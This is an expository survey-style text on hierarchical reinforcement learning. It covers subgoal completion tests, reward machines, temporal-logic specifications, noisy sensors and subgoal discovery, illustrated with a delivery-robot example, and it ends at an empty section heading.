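The loosest test is to ask a language model whether a subgoal is complete. The designer describes the subgoal in a sentence and needs no labelled examples. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o rendered images from a simulated driving task and asked whether conditions described in text were true. Its answers were nearly as useful for tracking progress through the task as those of a classifier trained on true labels. But they compared the two on 100 recorded episodes and did not train an agent on GPT-4o's answers. An agent rewarded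 according to a judge's answers has an incentive to find situations where the judge is wrong, and recordings of a random policy may contain few of them. The comparison also doesn't establish how accurately language models judge the subgoals of web agents.

### Reward machines

None of these tests takes earlier events into account. Suppose the delivery robot's state records only which square it is on, not whether it has the parcel. Whether the robot should earn a reward for putting something down at the desk then depends on what happened earlier. A reward like this is *non-Markovian*, and the standard learning methods don't apply to it directly.

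Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the *reward machine* in 2018 to provide the missing memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a cleaner definition and more ways to learn with one. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. The designer first chooses a set of *propositions*, which are statements that can be true or false at each step. A *labelling function* L(s, a, s′) takes the latest step and returns the set of propositions that hold. It contains the completion tests, which can be lines of code or classifiers. The machine has a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀ and, usually, some terminal states. A transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the propositions that hold, and gives the next machine state. A reward function δᵣ determines the agent's reward.

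In a *simple* reward machine, each transition gives a fixed reward. In the general form, each machine state has its own reward function, which can depend on the environment's state and the agent's action. For example, a designer needs the general form to penalize a robot for the force it applies to its joints.

Three propositions are enough for the delivery robot. "Picked" holds when the robot uses its pick-up action on the parcel's square, "put" holds when it uses its put-down action at the desk, and "wet" holds when it is on a wet square. The squares by the parcel and the desk are dry, so no two propositions ever hold together. The machine has four states:

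- *Not carrying* is the starting state. "Picked" moves the machine to *carrying*, and "wet" moves it to *failed*. Neither transition pays anything.
- *Carrying* has two ways out. "Put" moves the machine to *delivered* and pays 1, while "wet" moves it to *failed* and pays 0.
- *Delivered* is terminal, so the episode ends in success.
- *Failed* is terminal too, and the robot can earn nothing more.

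In every other case the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. On the best route, the labelling function outputs nothing for five moves, "picked" on the sixth action, nothing for ten more moves and "put" on the seventeenth action, when the robot receives its reward. If the robot goes straight to the desk and uses its put-down action with an empty gripper, the labelling function also outputs "put", but the machine is still in the *not carrying* state and gives no reward, which solves the problem of the missing coffee.

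The check still depends on which propositions the designer chooses. If the robot drops the parcel in a doorway, this machine stays in *carrying*, and the robot can earn the reward by going to the desk with nothing in its gripper. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a proposition for dropping the parcel and a transition back to *not carrying*.

An agent learns with a reward machine by treating the environment's state s and the machine's state u as one combined state, (s, u). The reward depends only on this pair and the next step, so the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process. The combined state space is larger, so the robot has to learn what to do on each square twice, once for *not carrying* and once for *carrying*.

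People can generate a machine from a plan instead of drawing it by hand. Illanes and colleagues use a symbolic planner to find a sequence of high-level actions, then turn that sequence into a machine with one state per completed action. If some actions can come in any order, the machine has a state for each possible set of completed actions. In their tests on new tasks, the agent had pretrained options and could choose only those that would advance the machine. It reached good policies after very few training steps, while an agent that executed one fixed plan soon stopped improving.

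### Reusing experience across machine states

An agent usually learns the reward for a step only by taking it. With a reward machine, it can also compute the reward the same step would have given in any other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method called *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM).

Suppose the robot uses its put-down action at the desk before it has found the parcel. The robot is in the machine state *not carrying*, so it earns 0. CRM also stores a second experience, in which the same action at the desk earns 1 in *carrying* and leads to *delivered*. The robot never had this second experience, but it is correct because it follows from the machine's rules. The robot may therefore learn how to get to the desk before it first picks up the parcel. Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy. The 2018 version,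 QRM, keeps a separate value function for each machine state. It is identical to CRM when the agent stores its values in a table, but can differ when the agent uses neural networks.

This reuse works because the robot's state leaves out the parcel. If the state included the contents of the gripper, the second experience would combine a machine state in which the robot is carrying a parcel with a robot state in which the gripper is empty. That combination never occurs, so the robot would gain nothing from learning about it.

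Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with ordinary learning on the combined state and with a hierarchical method, HRM, which learns one option for each transition of the machine. In the office simulation, over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies, because each option learns the shortest way to complete its own transition, regardless of what comes next. CRM's advantage over ordinary learning was much larger in a Minecraft-like world with ten tasks and rarer rewards, and smaller when the agent had only one office task to learn.

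Two tasks with a simulated running robot show when each method does better. In one, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. CRM averaged about nine laps by the end of training and HRM about six, because HRM ran into each turn at full speed and overshot. The ordinary learner was no better than random even after 30 million steps. In the other task, the robot had to run past a chain of markers to a distant point. HRM did best because it received a signal at every marker and running at full speed was nearly optimal. CRM was unreliable because imagining the robot in a different machine state didn't make the single distant reward easier to find. Both methods also need more computing time per step than ordinary learning, because CRM makes one update for every machine state and HRM makes one for every transition.

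Toro Icarte and colleagues also used the machine to generate extra rewards automatically through *potential-based shaping*. This method gives each state a score Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For the delivery robot with γ = 0.9, their procedure scores *not carrying* at −0.9, *carrying* at −1 and both terminal states at 0. Each ordinary move then earns 0.09 before the pick-up and 0.1 after it, and delivery earns 2. But driving onto a wet square earns 0.9 before the pick-up and 1 after it, because the theory requires both terminal states to have the same score. The robot still does best by delivering. From the charger, the 17-action route is worth about 1.085, while driving straight onto a wet square next to the charger or wandering forever is worth 0.9. Early in training, however, the wet floor will look attractive. In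 the experiments, shaping helped CRM and ordinary Q-learning in the grid worlds but not in the continuous environments, where it made every method worse in one set of multitask tests.

### Linear temporal logic

A designer can also write the task as a formula and let a program build the machine. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that temporal operators add richness to the purely logical goals of classical planning. *Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is the most common language of this kind in reinforcement learning. Its formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of steps, and three of its operators do most of the work:

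- F a, "eventually a", is true if a holds now or at some later step.
- G a, "always a", is true if a holds now and at every later step.
- a U b, "a until b", is true if b holds now or later and a holds at every step before that.

For the robot, "F put" requires it to use its put-down action at the desk at some point, and "G ¬wet" requires it to stay off wet squares forever (the sign ¬ means "not"). The whole delivery task is

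¬wet U (picked ∧ (¬wet U put))

where ∧ means "and". In words, the robot must stay off wet squares until it picks up the parcel, and from then on until it puts the parcel down at the desk.

One way to turn a formula into a machine is to work out, after each step, what the robot still has to do. This uses the fact that "a until b" is true if b holds now, or if a holds now and "a until b" is true from the next step on. After an ordinary move on a dry floor, the whole formula remains. After "picked", only ¬wet U put remains. After "put", nothing remains, so the formula becomes *true*. If the robot drives onto a wet square before then, no continuation can satisfy the formula, so it becomes *false*. These four formulas correspond exactly to *not carrying*, *carrying*, *delivered* and *failed*. To complete the reward machine, the designer only has to add a reward of 1 for arriving at *true*.

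The same procedure shows why "always" is a poor subgoal. G ¬wet stays unchanged after every dry step and becomes false after a wet one, so a program can detect when the robot breaks the rule but never when it has finished obeying it. Formulas can also produce very large machines. "Eventually a, eventually b, eventually c", with the errands in any order, needs a state for each set of completed errands, or eight states for three errands and 1,024 for ten.

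### Learning from a formula

A machine tracks what remains to be done, but the agent still has to learn how to do it. DiRL, which Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), turns a logical specification into a graph. Each vertex is a *subgoal region*, a set of states that satisfy some condition, and each edge is the task of getting from one region to another. DiRL trains a policy for each edge with reinforcement learning, then uses a shortest-path search to pick the route most likely to succeed.

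Suppose the robot's learned policies reach the south doorway 80% of the time without touching a wet square, and get from there to the desk 95% of the time. Through the north door, the figures are 95% and 90%. The southern route succeeds 76% of the time and the northern one about 86%, so the planner chooses the northern route even though it is two moves longer.

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* reports that DiRL improves significantly on earlier methods in complex continuous control tasks. It also describes two limitations. First, DiRL assumes that training can start from any state the agent has seen before. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would first have to drive to that state using the policies it has already learned. Second, DiRL chooses one route for each region, although the best route may depend on where the agent is within the region.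 If a region covers a whole corridor, robots at the north and south ends get the same plan.

More recent work tries to avoid retraining for every new formula. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) trains an agent on many tasks and then tests it on formulas it hasn't seen. One of them is ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))), which has the same form as the delivery task with one more stage. Others contain more conditions to avoid, so the agent has to trade progress against safety, and a separate group describes tasks that never end. *SpecRLBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of generalization. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) extends the idea to physical robots that receive their formulas only when they start to act. It ranks possible behaviours by what a learned model predicts they will accomplish. The completion test is then a learned prediction, so the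 formula is only as reliable as that prediction.

### When the checks are wrong

Suppose a task has five subgoals, and the check on each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five checks are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten subgoals, this falls to about 60%. For all five checks to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

It matters a great deal whether the checks fail independently. If all five use the same camera and fail together whenever the light is poor, all five are right 95% of the time. Repeated readings, by contrast, make an error more likely. If a gripper sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of its readings and the robot reads it after each of the five moves to the parcel, the robot will get through all five without a false alarm only 95% of the time.

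False alarms are especially damaging when the event is rare. Parac and colleagues consider a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, on a grid where 2 of the 108 squares have coffee. Out of 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, 200 come from coffee squares and produce 198 correct reports of coffee. The other 10,600 produce 106 false ones. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there is coffee is therefore only 198/304, or about 65%.

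A reward machine carries such errors forward, because each machine state depends on the one before. After one false "picked", the delivery robot's machine is in *carrying*, and every later decision relies on that wrong state. The robot could instead keep a probability for each machine state. If a reading made "picked" 65% likely, the robot would put 0.65 on *carrying* and 0.35 on *not carrying*, and update both after every step.

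Li and colleagues show how this remedy can fail. In one of their environments, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. At one square, it estimates a 0.3 probability of gold. If it digs there twice and treats the two readings as independent, its estimated probability of having gold rises to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. But the second dig gives it no new information, since the square either yields gold every time or never does. Agents trained with this method learned to dig repeatedly at one square. In a cleaning task, they often stayed in the entrance hall and never went into the kitchen, while their estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising.

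Agents that ignored uncertainty found other loopholes. In the driving task, the car has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the colour of the traffic light when reversing through a junction. An agent that accepted its classifier's best guess as fact often reversed through red lights to save time. Li and colleagues got much better results by training a network to estimate the machine state directly from the whole history of observations, so that it could learn which readings were linked. The resulting agent performed nearly as well as one with perfect labels in all their environments. But the network needs training data labelled with the true machine state, and each machine needs a new network. All the agents received the true rewards during training, so only their view of their own progress was noisy.

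Parac and colleagues study a harder case, in which the agent has to learn the machine itself from noisy reports. Their method, Prob-IRM, samples several possible versions of each recorded episode and searches for a simple machine that explains most of them, so it can disregard episodes that look like sensor errors. With one noisy sensor, its agents did about as well in most tasks as agents given a correct handwritten machine, but took longer to reach that level. An earlier method that treats every report as true did well in most tasks with perfect sensors, but much worse with noisy ones.

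When reports were 80% reliable, agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Their performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five, because error-free recordings became too rare to learn from. When a cut-off replaced the probabilities, the results depended heavily on its value. A cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but at 0.9 the agent learned nothing, because no report was more than 80% certain and so every report was rejected.

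In one experiment, the learned machine did better than the correct one. Because every relevant sensor was noisy, the correct machine assigned a little more probability at each step to the task being finished. The program ended the episode once the total probability of the terminal states reached one half, sometimes before the agent had finished the task. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly, so its episodes ended too early less often. A designer who specifies a task perfectly may therefore still need to change the machine to suit the sensors.

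For Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always learns for certain whether the episode as a whole has succeeded, for instance from a human supervisor. The method compares this outcome with the reward machine's estimate to decide when to look for a new machine. The results therefore don't show how the method would perform if the check on the objective were as noisy as the checks on the subgoals.

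## Where do subgoals come from?

A designer who knew the building chose the delivery robot's subgoals. An agent can also find subgoals in its own experience, or take them from a model trained on text or on recordings of other agents. Each source needs something different and produces a different kind of subgoal.

| Source | What it needs | What the subgoals are |
|---|---|---|
| A human expert | Knowledge of the task and its layout | Named conditions, each with a test |
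| A map of which states connect | Experience of both sides of each doorway | Particular states, or borders between regions |
| Reward alone | Rewards frequent enough to learn from | Learned stopping rules without names |
| Experiments with candidate subgoals | A list of the candidates | An order among the listed conditions |
| Rules about sensor readings | Discrete sensors and some lucky successes | Combinations of sensor readings |
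| Recorded behaviour | Recordings of agents that pursued subgoals | Learned vectors |
| A language model | Training text about similar tasks | Sentences |

### Hand design

An expert's subgoals usually come with a name and a test, so people can read them and programs can check them. But they are only as good as the expert's knowledge. An expert who had seen only room A would probably send the delivery robot through the slower north door.

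A poor subgoal can also make planning harder. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, score subgoals by both effects. For an agent in state s that plans a route to subgoal z, the score is

R(s, z) = E[ −(length of the route) − (time spent planning it) ]

A plan's score is the sum of its subgoals' scores, and the best set of subgoals has the highest average score over all the tasks the agent may face.

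Suppose the robot is on a large open floor and its goal is ten squares east. Breadth-first search examines squares in order of their distance from the start, so it may examine all 221 squares within ten moves. With a subgoal halfway along, the robot needs two searches of up to 61 squares each, or 122 in total. A subgoal five squares east and five north is ten moves from both the start and the goal, so the robot examines up to 442 squares and its route takes 20 moves. If the score drops by one for each square examined and each move made, the worst-case scores are −231 with no subgoal, −132 with the halfway subgoal and −462 with the northern one.

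The best subgoal also depends on how the agent searches. Correa and colleagues found that an agent that wanders at random did worse with even a well-placed midpoint as a subgoal, because such an agent often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint.

### Bottlenecks

An agent without an expert can look for subgoals in the layout of its environment. One candidate is a *bottleneck*, a state that many routes have to pass through, such as a doorway. Suppose two rooms of three by three squares are connected by a single doorway in the middle of the wall between them. We can score a square by counting the pairs of other squares whose shortest routes pass through it, with a pair counting as a fraction if only some of its shortest routes do. The 18 squares inside the rooms form 153 pairs, and the doorway scores 81 because 81 of those pairs (9 × 9) have one square in each room. A corner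 far from the doorway scores only about 1.3.

This measure, *betweenness centrality*, is how often a state appears on the shortest paths between other states. It locates the passage between the rooms but not the exact square. The squares on either side of the doorway score 85 each because they also lie on some routes within their own room. A program therefore needs another rule to avoid choosing three adjacent squares as subgoals.

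The robot's real building has two doors, so neither is on every route. But the robot's state also includes whether it has the parcel, and every route from not having it to having it includes the pick-up. The pick-up is therefore a bottleneck wherever the doors are.

*Spectral methods* look for the border between regions instead. They give each state a number and make the numbers of connected states as similar as possible. The numbers must add up to zero and can't all be zero, which rules out giving every state the same number. Suppose each of two rooms has three states, all connected to one another, and a single connection joins the rooms. The best numbers are 1, 1 and 0.56 in one room and −0.56, −1 and −1 in the other. The sign shows which room a state is in, and the biggest jump between connected states is at the doorway. These numbers are an eigenvector of a matrix that records the connections,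 and the set of a matrix's eigenvalues is its spectrum. The method divides the states into regions, but the designer still has to choose the last state of one region or the first state of the next as the subgoal.

Both methods need a graph of the states, and the agent can't add a doorway to that graph until it has gone through the doorway. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) describes two alternatives that don't need the whole graph. McGovern and Barto (2001) compared successful runs with failed ones and kept the states that were common in successes and absent from failures. Konidaris and Barto (2009) worked backwards from the goal. Their agent learns a skill that reaches the goal, finds the states from which that skill is likely to succeed, and makes those states the next subgoal. With either alternative, the agent has to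 reach the goal before it can find subgoals, so they can't help it get there the first time.

### How people choose subgoals

Correa and colleagues tested whether people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. Each participant learned to travel around one of 30 networks, each with eight locations marked by icons. The researchers placed the icons at random around a circle so that distance on the screen was unrelated to the number of moves between locations. During a trip, participants could see only the connections from their current location. After 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones, they answered questions about ten trips, such as which location they would visit along the way. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers analysed the 806 who had travelled efficiently enough.

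Correa and colleagues compared several theories that derive subgoals from a general principle. Of these theories, the one that best predicted people's answers says that people choose subgoals that minimize route length plus planning time, for a search that tries short routes before longer ones. Two earlier theories, which explain subgoals as a way to infer the structure of the environment or to describe good routes compactly, did worse. But betweenness centrality predicted the answers better than any of these theories, and better than a spectral method called QCut. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like centrality as a shortcut to planning with little computation. People probably don't calculate it fully, because they would have to find the shortest paths between all pairs of locations.

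Participants who named subgoals more often had taken shorter routes, with a correlation of −0.29 between naming subgoals and route length. The evidence about which subgoals people use comes mostly from what they reported after the trips. The instructions suggested that subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about how often they use any.

Cheng and Brown (2024), in *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*, take subgoals from stored routes after removing any loops. If a robot went from the charger to a cupboard, back to the charger and then to the door, removing the loop would leave only the trip from the charger to the door, so the cupboard would not become a subgoal. They report faster learning in grid navigation and robot-arm tasks. In a treasure-hunting task, they found similarities between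 parts of their model and activity in human brain regions, including the basal ganglia.

### Learning options from reward alone

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, do without a separate search for subgoals. The designer chooses only how many options the agent should have. The agent then learns the policy inside each option, its termination condition and the high-level policy together, all from the environment's reward. The termination condition depends on the *advantage* of continuing:

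A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Q(s, o) is the value of continuing option o in state s, and V(s) is the value of choosing an option afresh. If the advantage, Q(s, o) − V(s), is negative, another choice looks better, and the update makes the option more likely to stop in that state.

Bacon and colleagues tested learned options in the four-room grid world, where a third of moves failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. The goal was in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. Over 350 runs, agents with learned options adapted to the new goal faster than two flat agents. The options were also more likely to stop near doorways, although the agents had no prior information that doorways were useful.

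However, options learned from reward often collapse into single steps or into one option that runs for the whole task, as Vezhnevets and colleagues reported. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that the agent is then no different from a flat one. Reward alone gives the agent little reason to prefer long options, because single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. If V(s) is the value of the best option, the current option's advantage over it is never positive, so the updates can only make options more likely to stop. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), one option can take over when the agent gives up on the others too soon.

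Klissarov and colleagues describe a common remedy for very short options, in which the designer adds a *deliberation cost* c to the advantage. If continuing south is worth 0.40 to the delivery robot and the best alternative is worth 0.41, the advantage is −0.01, which favours stopping. With c = 0.02, it becomes +0.01, which favours continuing. But the designer has to find a suitable c for each environment, and if c is too large, options continue even when switching is clearly better. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* instead rewards the agent for having options that behave differently, and changes how it learns when to stop. In 2025, Klissarov and colleagues still considered a general solution an open problem.

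Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, found that learned stopping points may not be what makes option-critic work. In a version of the four-room task that deducts one point per move, raising the number of options from one to eight cut the expected journey from about 963 steps to 117. When they forced the agent to choose a new option after every action, the same increase still cut the journey to about 122 steps.

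The extra options helped because each one was unreliable. In the original settings, an option's policy is so sensitive to early experience that an estimated advantage of only 0.032 raises an action's probability from 25% to over 99.9%. The option then almost never takes another action in that state. Liu and Jing found that an option was stuck on a wrong action in about 60% of states, however many options the agent had. But the share of states where every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

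Liu and Jing found that a simpler remedy worked better. In the original task, where only the goal earns a reward, they made the agent take a random action 10% of the time during the second half of training. With a single option, this cut the expected journey from 307 steps to 55, with a reduction in all 350 runs. An agent with eight options and no random actions needed 56 steps. These results come from one small grid with extreme settings, and in neural-network versions learned termination did not consistently help or hurt. The grid results still undermine the best-known demonstration that options learned from reward help because they last longer than one action.

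### Learning which subgoals lead to others

A bottleneck in a floor plan shows the agent where to go, but not what it needs to bring. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) propose a method, hierarchical reinforcement learning via causality (HRC), in which the agent learns such requirements by experiment. In their example, a craftsman needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe, and only the pickaxe earns a reward. The agent knows that wood, stone and pickaxes exist, but not how they are related.

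1. The agent practises getting each item and learns to get wood and stone, which need nothing else.
2. It chooses an item that it can now get reliably, such as stone. It gets stone on purpose in many trials, takes random actions as well, and records what else it obtains.
3. For each item, a program fits a model that predicts from the agent's present items whether it will obtain that one next. Items with positive weights in the model count as requirements.
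4. The agent practises any item whose requirements it can now meet, and then returns to step 2.

A pickaxe requires both wood and stone. Once the agent collects wood on purpose as well as stone, its random actions sometimes produce a pickaxe, and the program links the pickaxe to both materials. Khorasani and colleagues call a subgoal that needs all its requirements an AND subgoal, while an OR subgoal needs only one.

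Getting an item on purpose is an *intervention*, because the agent sets one condition itself and sees what changes. Passive observation can mislead. For example, if wood lies near the starting point, the agent will usually have wood by the time it finds stone, so a program that learns only from observation might infer that stone requires wood.

The agent also has to decide which item to test next. HRC can choose the one with the largest estimated effect on the final goal, or the one that seems to be on the shortest path to it. Khorasani and colleagues prove that when the requirements form a tree with n subgoals and a fixed number of branches at each point, the training needed grows no faster than log²(n) if the agent chooses this way, and at least as fast as n² if it chooses at random. For 1,000 subgoals, log²(n) is about 48 and n² is a million, although the constants that multiply them also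 matter.

In simulated graphs of requirements, both ways of choosing needed less training than random choice, and the reduction was largest when there were few connections. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft that gave a reward only for the final item, every version of HRC learned faster than five earlier methods, including hierarchical actor-critic and hindsight experience replay. The program's graph of requirements contained an average of 12.3 errors, compared with 19.8 for an earlier causal discovery method. It had fewer false links (6.3 instead of 15.6) but missed more real ones (6.0 instead of 4.2). The proof assumes an error-free graph, so the reduction in training it guarantees doesn't directly apply to the game.

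HRC discovers how subgoals are related, but the subgoals themselves come from a list of items that the agent receives at the start. It also assumes that a completed subgoal stays completed. That is true of learning a skill, but the delivery robot can put its parcel down again in the wrong place.

### Graphs of learned subgoals

When the high-level policy produces learned vectors as subgoals, there is no list of subgoals to start from, but the agent can still build a graph of which vectors it can reach from which others. *DHRL* (2022) places such a graph between the two levels of the hierarchy. The high-level policy picks a distant subgoal, and a search through the graph finds waypoints along the way for the low-level policy. The high level can then plan far ahead while the low level only has to reach nearby waypoints. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning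 via Latent Landmark Graphs* (2023) uses a graph of learned landmarks to decide when to explore and when to use what the agent already knows.

Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Enhancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Subgoal Graph Learning*, keep updating the graph during training. They use it to direct the agent to subgoals at the edge of the region it has explored, where new states are most likely. They also use it to have the agent imitate its own past experience, both to return to that edge and to train its policies. A delivery robot that had explored only room A would therefore spend more time in the doorways and less in the corners. Zhang and Xing report faster exploration and better results than existing methods on long continuous control tasks. The graph shows how the subgoals connect, but they are still points in a learned space with no stated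 meaning.

### Subgoals as new predicates

Demin and Ponomaryov designed an agent that discovers subgoals people can read. It moves around a 25-by-25 grid containing numbered types of items. It can pick up an item of type 3 only if it already has one of type 2, and an item of type 2 only if it already has one of type 1. Its sensors detect what is in nearby squares and whether it has just picked something up, but not what it is carrying.

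The agent first acts at random and turns the results into rules with probabilities. For example, one rule is that if a type-1 item is on the right and the agent turns right, the item will be in front. The agent then chains rules into policies and scores each policy by multiplying the probabilities of its rules, so one unreliable rule lowers the score of the whole policy.

The agent finds a subgoal when knowing about an earlier event would make a plan more reliable. Suppose it has tried ten times to pick up a type-3 item in front of it and succeeded three times. It had a type-2 item in all three successes and in none of the failures. The program then adds a new predicate, which Demin and Ponomaryov call *HasType2* in their example, to the agent's rules. The predicate is true if the agent has earlier been on a square with a type-2 item and picked it up. Adding this condition raises the rule's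 success rate from 30% to 100%. In the experiments, the program kept a new predicate only if it raised the average success rate by at least 20 percentage points.

The agent can then look for subgoals of *HasType2*, so the hierarchy can have any number of levels. Each subgoal is a combination of sensor readings that a person can look up. The agent needs only a description of the goal, not a reward function. In the task with three types of item, the agent did well after its first 2,000 random actions, while a version limited to one subgoal struggled.

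Demin and Ponomaryov call these results preliminary and did not compare their method with other learning methods. Performance varied widely because the agent moved at random whenever the items it needed were out of sensor range. The method depends on a small set of discrete sensors, and the agent must reach the goal by chance at least once before it can discover a subgoal.

### Subgoals from pretrained models

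A language model can propose subgoals before the agent has tried the task, as Gemini does for web agents. The subgoals are written as sentences, so people can read them. But the model can draw only on its training text and the prompt. For a parcel delivery task, it might sensibly suggest going through a door, but it couldn't determine that the south door is the better one. It might also suggest fetching a key card in a building that has none.

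Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals inside a model trained on actions instead of text, in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a network to predict an agent's next action from its observations and actions so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. The training data came from agents that visited coloured squares in a set order, either in a small grid world or as a simulated four-legged robot. The data included no rewards or subgoal labels.

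To predict well, the network had to infer where the recorded agent was heading. A simple classifier could identify the current subgoal from the network's activations, and its confidence in the right answer grew as the agent moved. To control the network, the researchers trained one small adjustment to its activations for each subgoal. By applying these adjustments in the right order, they could make the network complete longer sequences than any in its training data.

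Those adjustments needed subgoal labels. To do without them, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and trained a second one, the *metacontroller*, to adjust its activations. At each step t, the metacontroller proposes a new code z̃ₜ and combines it with the previous one:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

When the gate βₜ is near 0, the old code stays in use, and when βₜ is near 1, the new code replaces it. During this training, the metacontroller receives the whole recording, including future steps. It learns to improve the prediction of each action, with a penalty for passing on too much information.

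The gate learned to stay near 0 and jump to nearly 1 when the recorded agent changed subgoals, although nobody had rewarded the metacontroller for switching rarely. The codes also had consistent meanings, such as "go to blue", in layouts the metacontroller had not seen. When the researchers trained both networks together instead of freezing the first, the metacontroller usually switched once, at the start, and then kept the same code, which is the same collapse as when one option covers the whole task.

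In the last stage, a new policy that couldn't see the future was trained by reinforcement learning to choose the codes. The grid task was to visit twelve colours in order, with one reward at the end. Each recording had covered only six colours, in three subgoals of two colours each. The frozen network had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the new tasks by sampling single actions, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. An agent that picked at random among four perfectly reliable subgoals would get all six choices right once in 4,096 attempts on average.

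The new policy reached a high success rate in both environments. Ordinary fine-tuning, an earlier hierarchical method, the jointly trained version and a version forced to switch at every step all still failed after a million episodes. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the setting was highly controlled. The tasks were sequences of a few fixed subgoals, and the recordings came from agents that were already pursuing them. The metacontroller therefore recovered a decomposition already in the data. The experiments don't test whether it could find a useful one in recordings of less orderly behaviour.

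## When does decomposition make learning and planning easier?

Suppose a task takes 12 steps and the agent has four possible actions at each step. There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of actions. If the designer supplies three subgoals four steps apart, the last of which is the objective, the agent can search for each four-action stretch separately. That leaves 3 × 4⁴ = 768 sequences to try, about 22,000 times fewer.

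The agent gets this saving only if it knows the subgoals and their order and can check when it has reached each one. Without a check, it can't tell which of the 256 possible openings was right, so it has to try every opening with every continuation, which is 16.8 million sequences again. If the agent has to choose three subgoals in order from a list of ten, there are 720 possible plans. Trying 768 sequences for each plan takes about 553,000 tries, only 30 times fewer than with no subgoals. The saving also depends on how the subgoals are spaced. With a single subgoal after two steps, the remaining ten steps alone have more than a million sequences.

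The gain is also smaller than 22,000 for most learning methods, because they share information between sequences that pass through the same state. On an open floor, a robot can reach only 313 squares within 12 moves. If it learns what each of its four moves does on each square, it has 1,252 combinations of square and move to learn. With a subgoal every four moves, each stretch covers at most 41 squares, so the total falls to 492 combinations, a reduction by a factor of about 2.5.

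### Finding a reward and learning from it

Decomposition saves a lot of work in finding a reward by chance, but little in learning from experience the agent already has. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) defines a measure of difficulty for each in deterministic tasks where only the goal earns a reward. Learning difficulty is |A| × d, where |A| is the number of available actions and d is the number of decisions in the shortest solution, averaged over starting states. Exploration difficulty is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that an agent choosing at random reaches the goal. As solutions get longer, learning difficulty grows in proportion to their length, while the number of random attempts needed grows exponentially.

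The delivery robot has six actions and a 17-action route, so its learning difficulty is 6 × 17 = 102. Adding the four options "fetch", "south", "north" and "deliver" gives it at most ten choices at a time but shortens the route to three decisions, so the difficulty falls to 10 × 3 = 30, about a third of the original. The chance of finding the best route at random improves much more, from one in 17 trillion to at least one in 1,000.

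Badly chosen skills make both problems worse. A *macroaction* is a fixed sequence of actions that runs regardless of the state. If the designer adds four macroactions that are useless for deliveries, the robot still needs 17 single actions but now picks each from ten choices. Its learning difficulty rises to 170, and a random agent becomes about 5,900 times less likely to take the best route. Li and colleagues prove that macroactions can increase either measure in some environments. They also show that skills help less when solutions are hard to compress, which means the solutions share few patterns that a small set of skills could replace.

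The measures were tested on four small tasks, including a sliding puzzle and a 2×2 Rubik's cube. Each task had 32 versions with different sets of actions, most of which included randomly generated macroactions. A combination of the two measures predicted well how much experience four learning algorithms needed. The proofs assume that actions always have the same effect, so they don't directly cover a robot on a slippery floor.

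### Credit assignment and model errors

Options also speed up credit assignment, as when they cut the number of deliveries before credit reached the robot's first decision from 17 to three. A flat agent can get much of this benefit from *n-step returns*, which update an estimate using the next n rewards instead of one:

target = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a)

With n = 6, credit reaches the charger on the third delivery, just as it does with the three options. But the target depends on all six recorded actions, so if the robot took a good first step and then wandered, the estimate for the good step will be too low.

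The third possible benefit is more accurate planning. A planner that predicts one step at a time feeds each prediction into the next, so errors build up. As Klissarov and colleagues explain, a model of a whole option covers the same distance in fewer predictions. If the robot's one-step model is right 99% of the time, it predicts all 17 steps correctly about 84% of the time. Three option models that are each right 97% of the time do so about 91% of the time. However, the agent has to learn directly from experience where each option ends, because an option model that only chains together one-step predictions has the same errors.

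### When is a gain provable?

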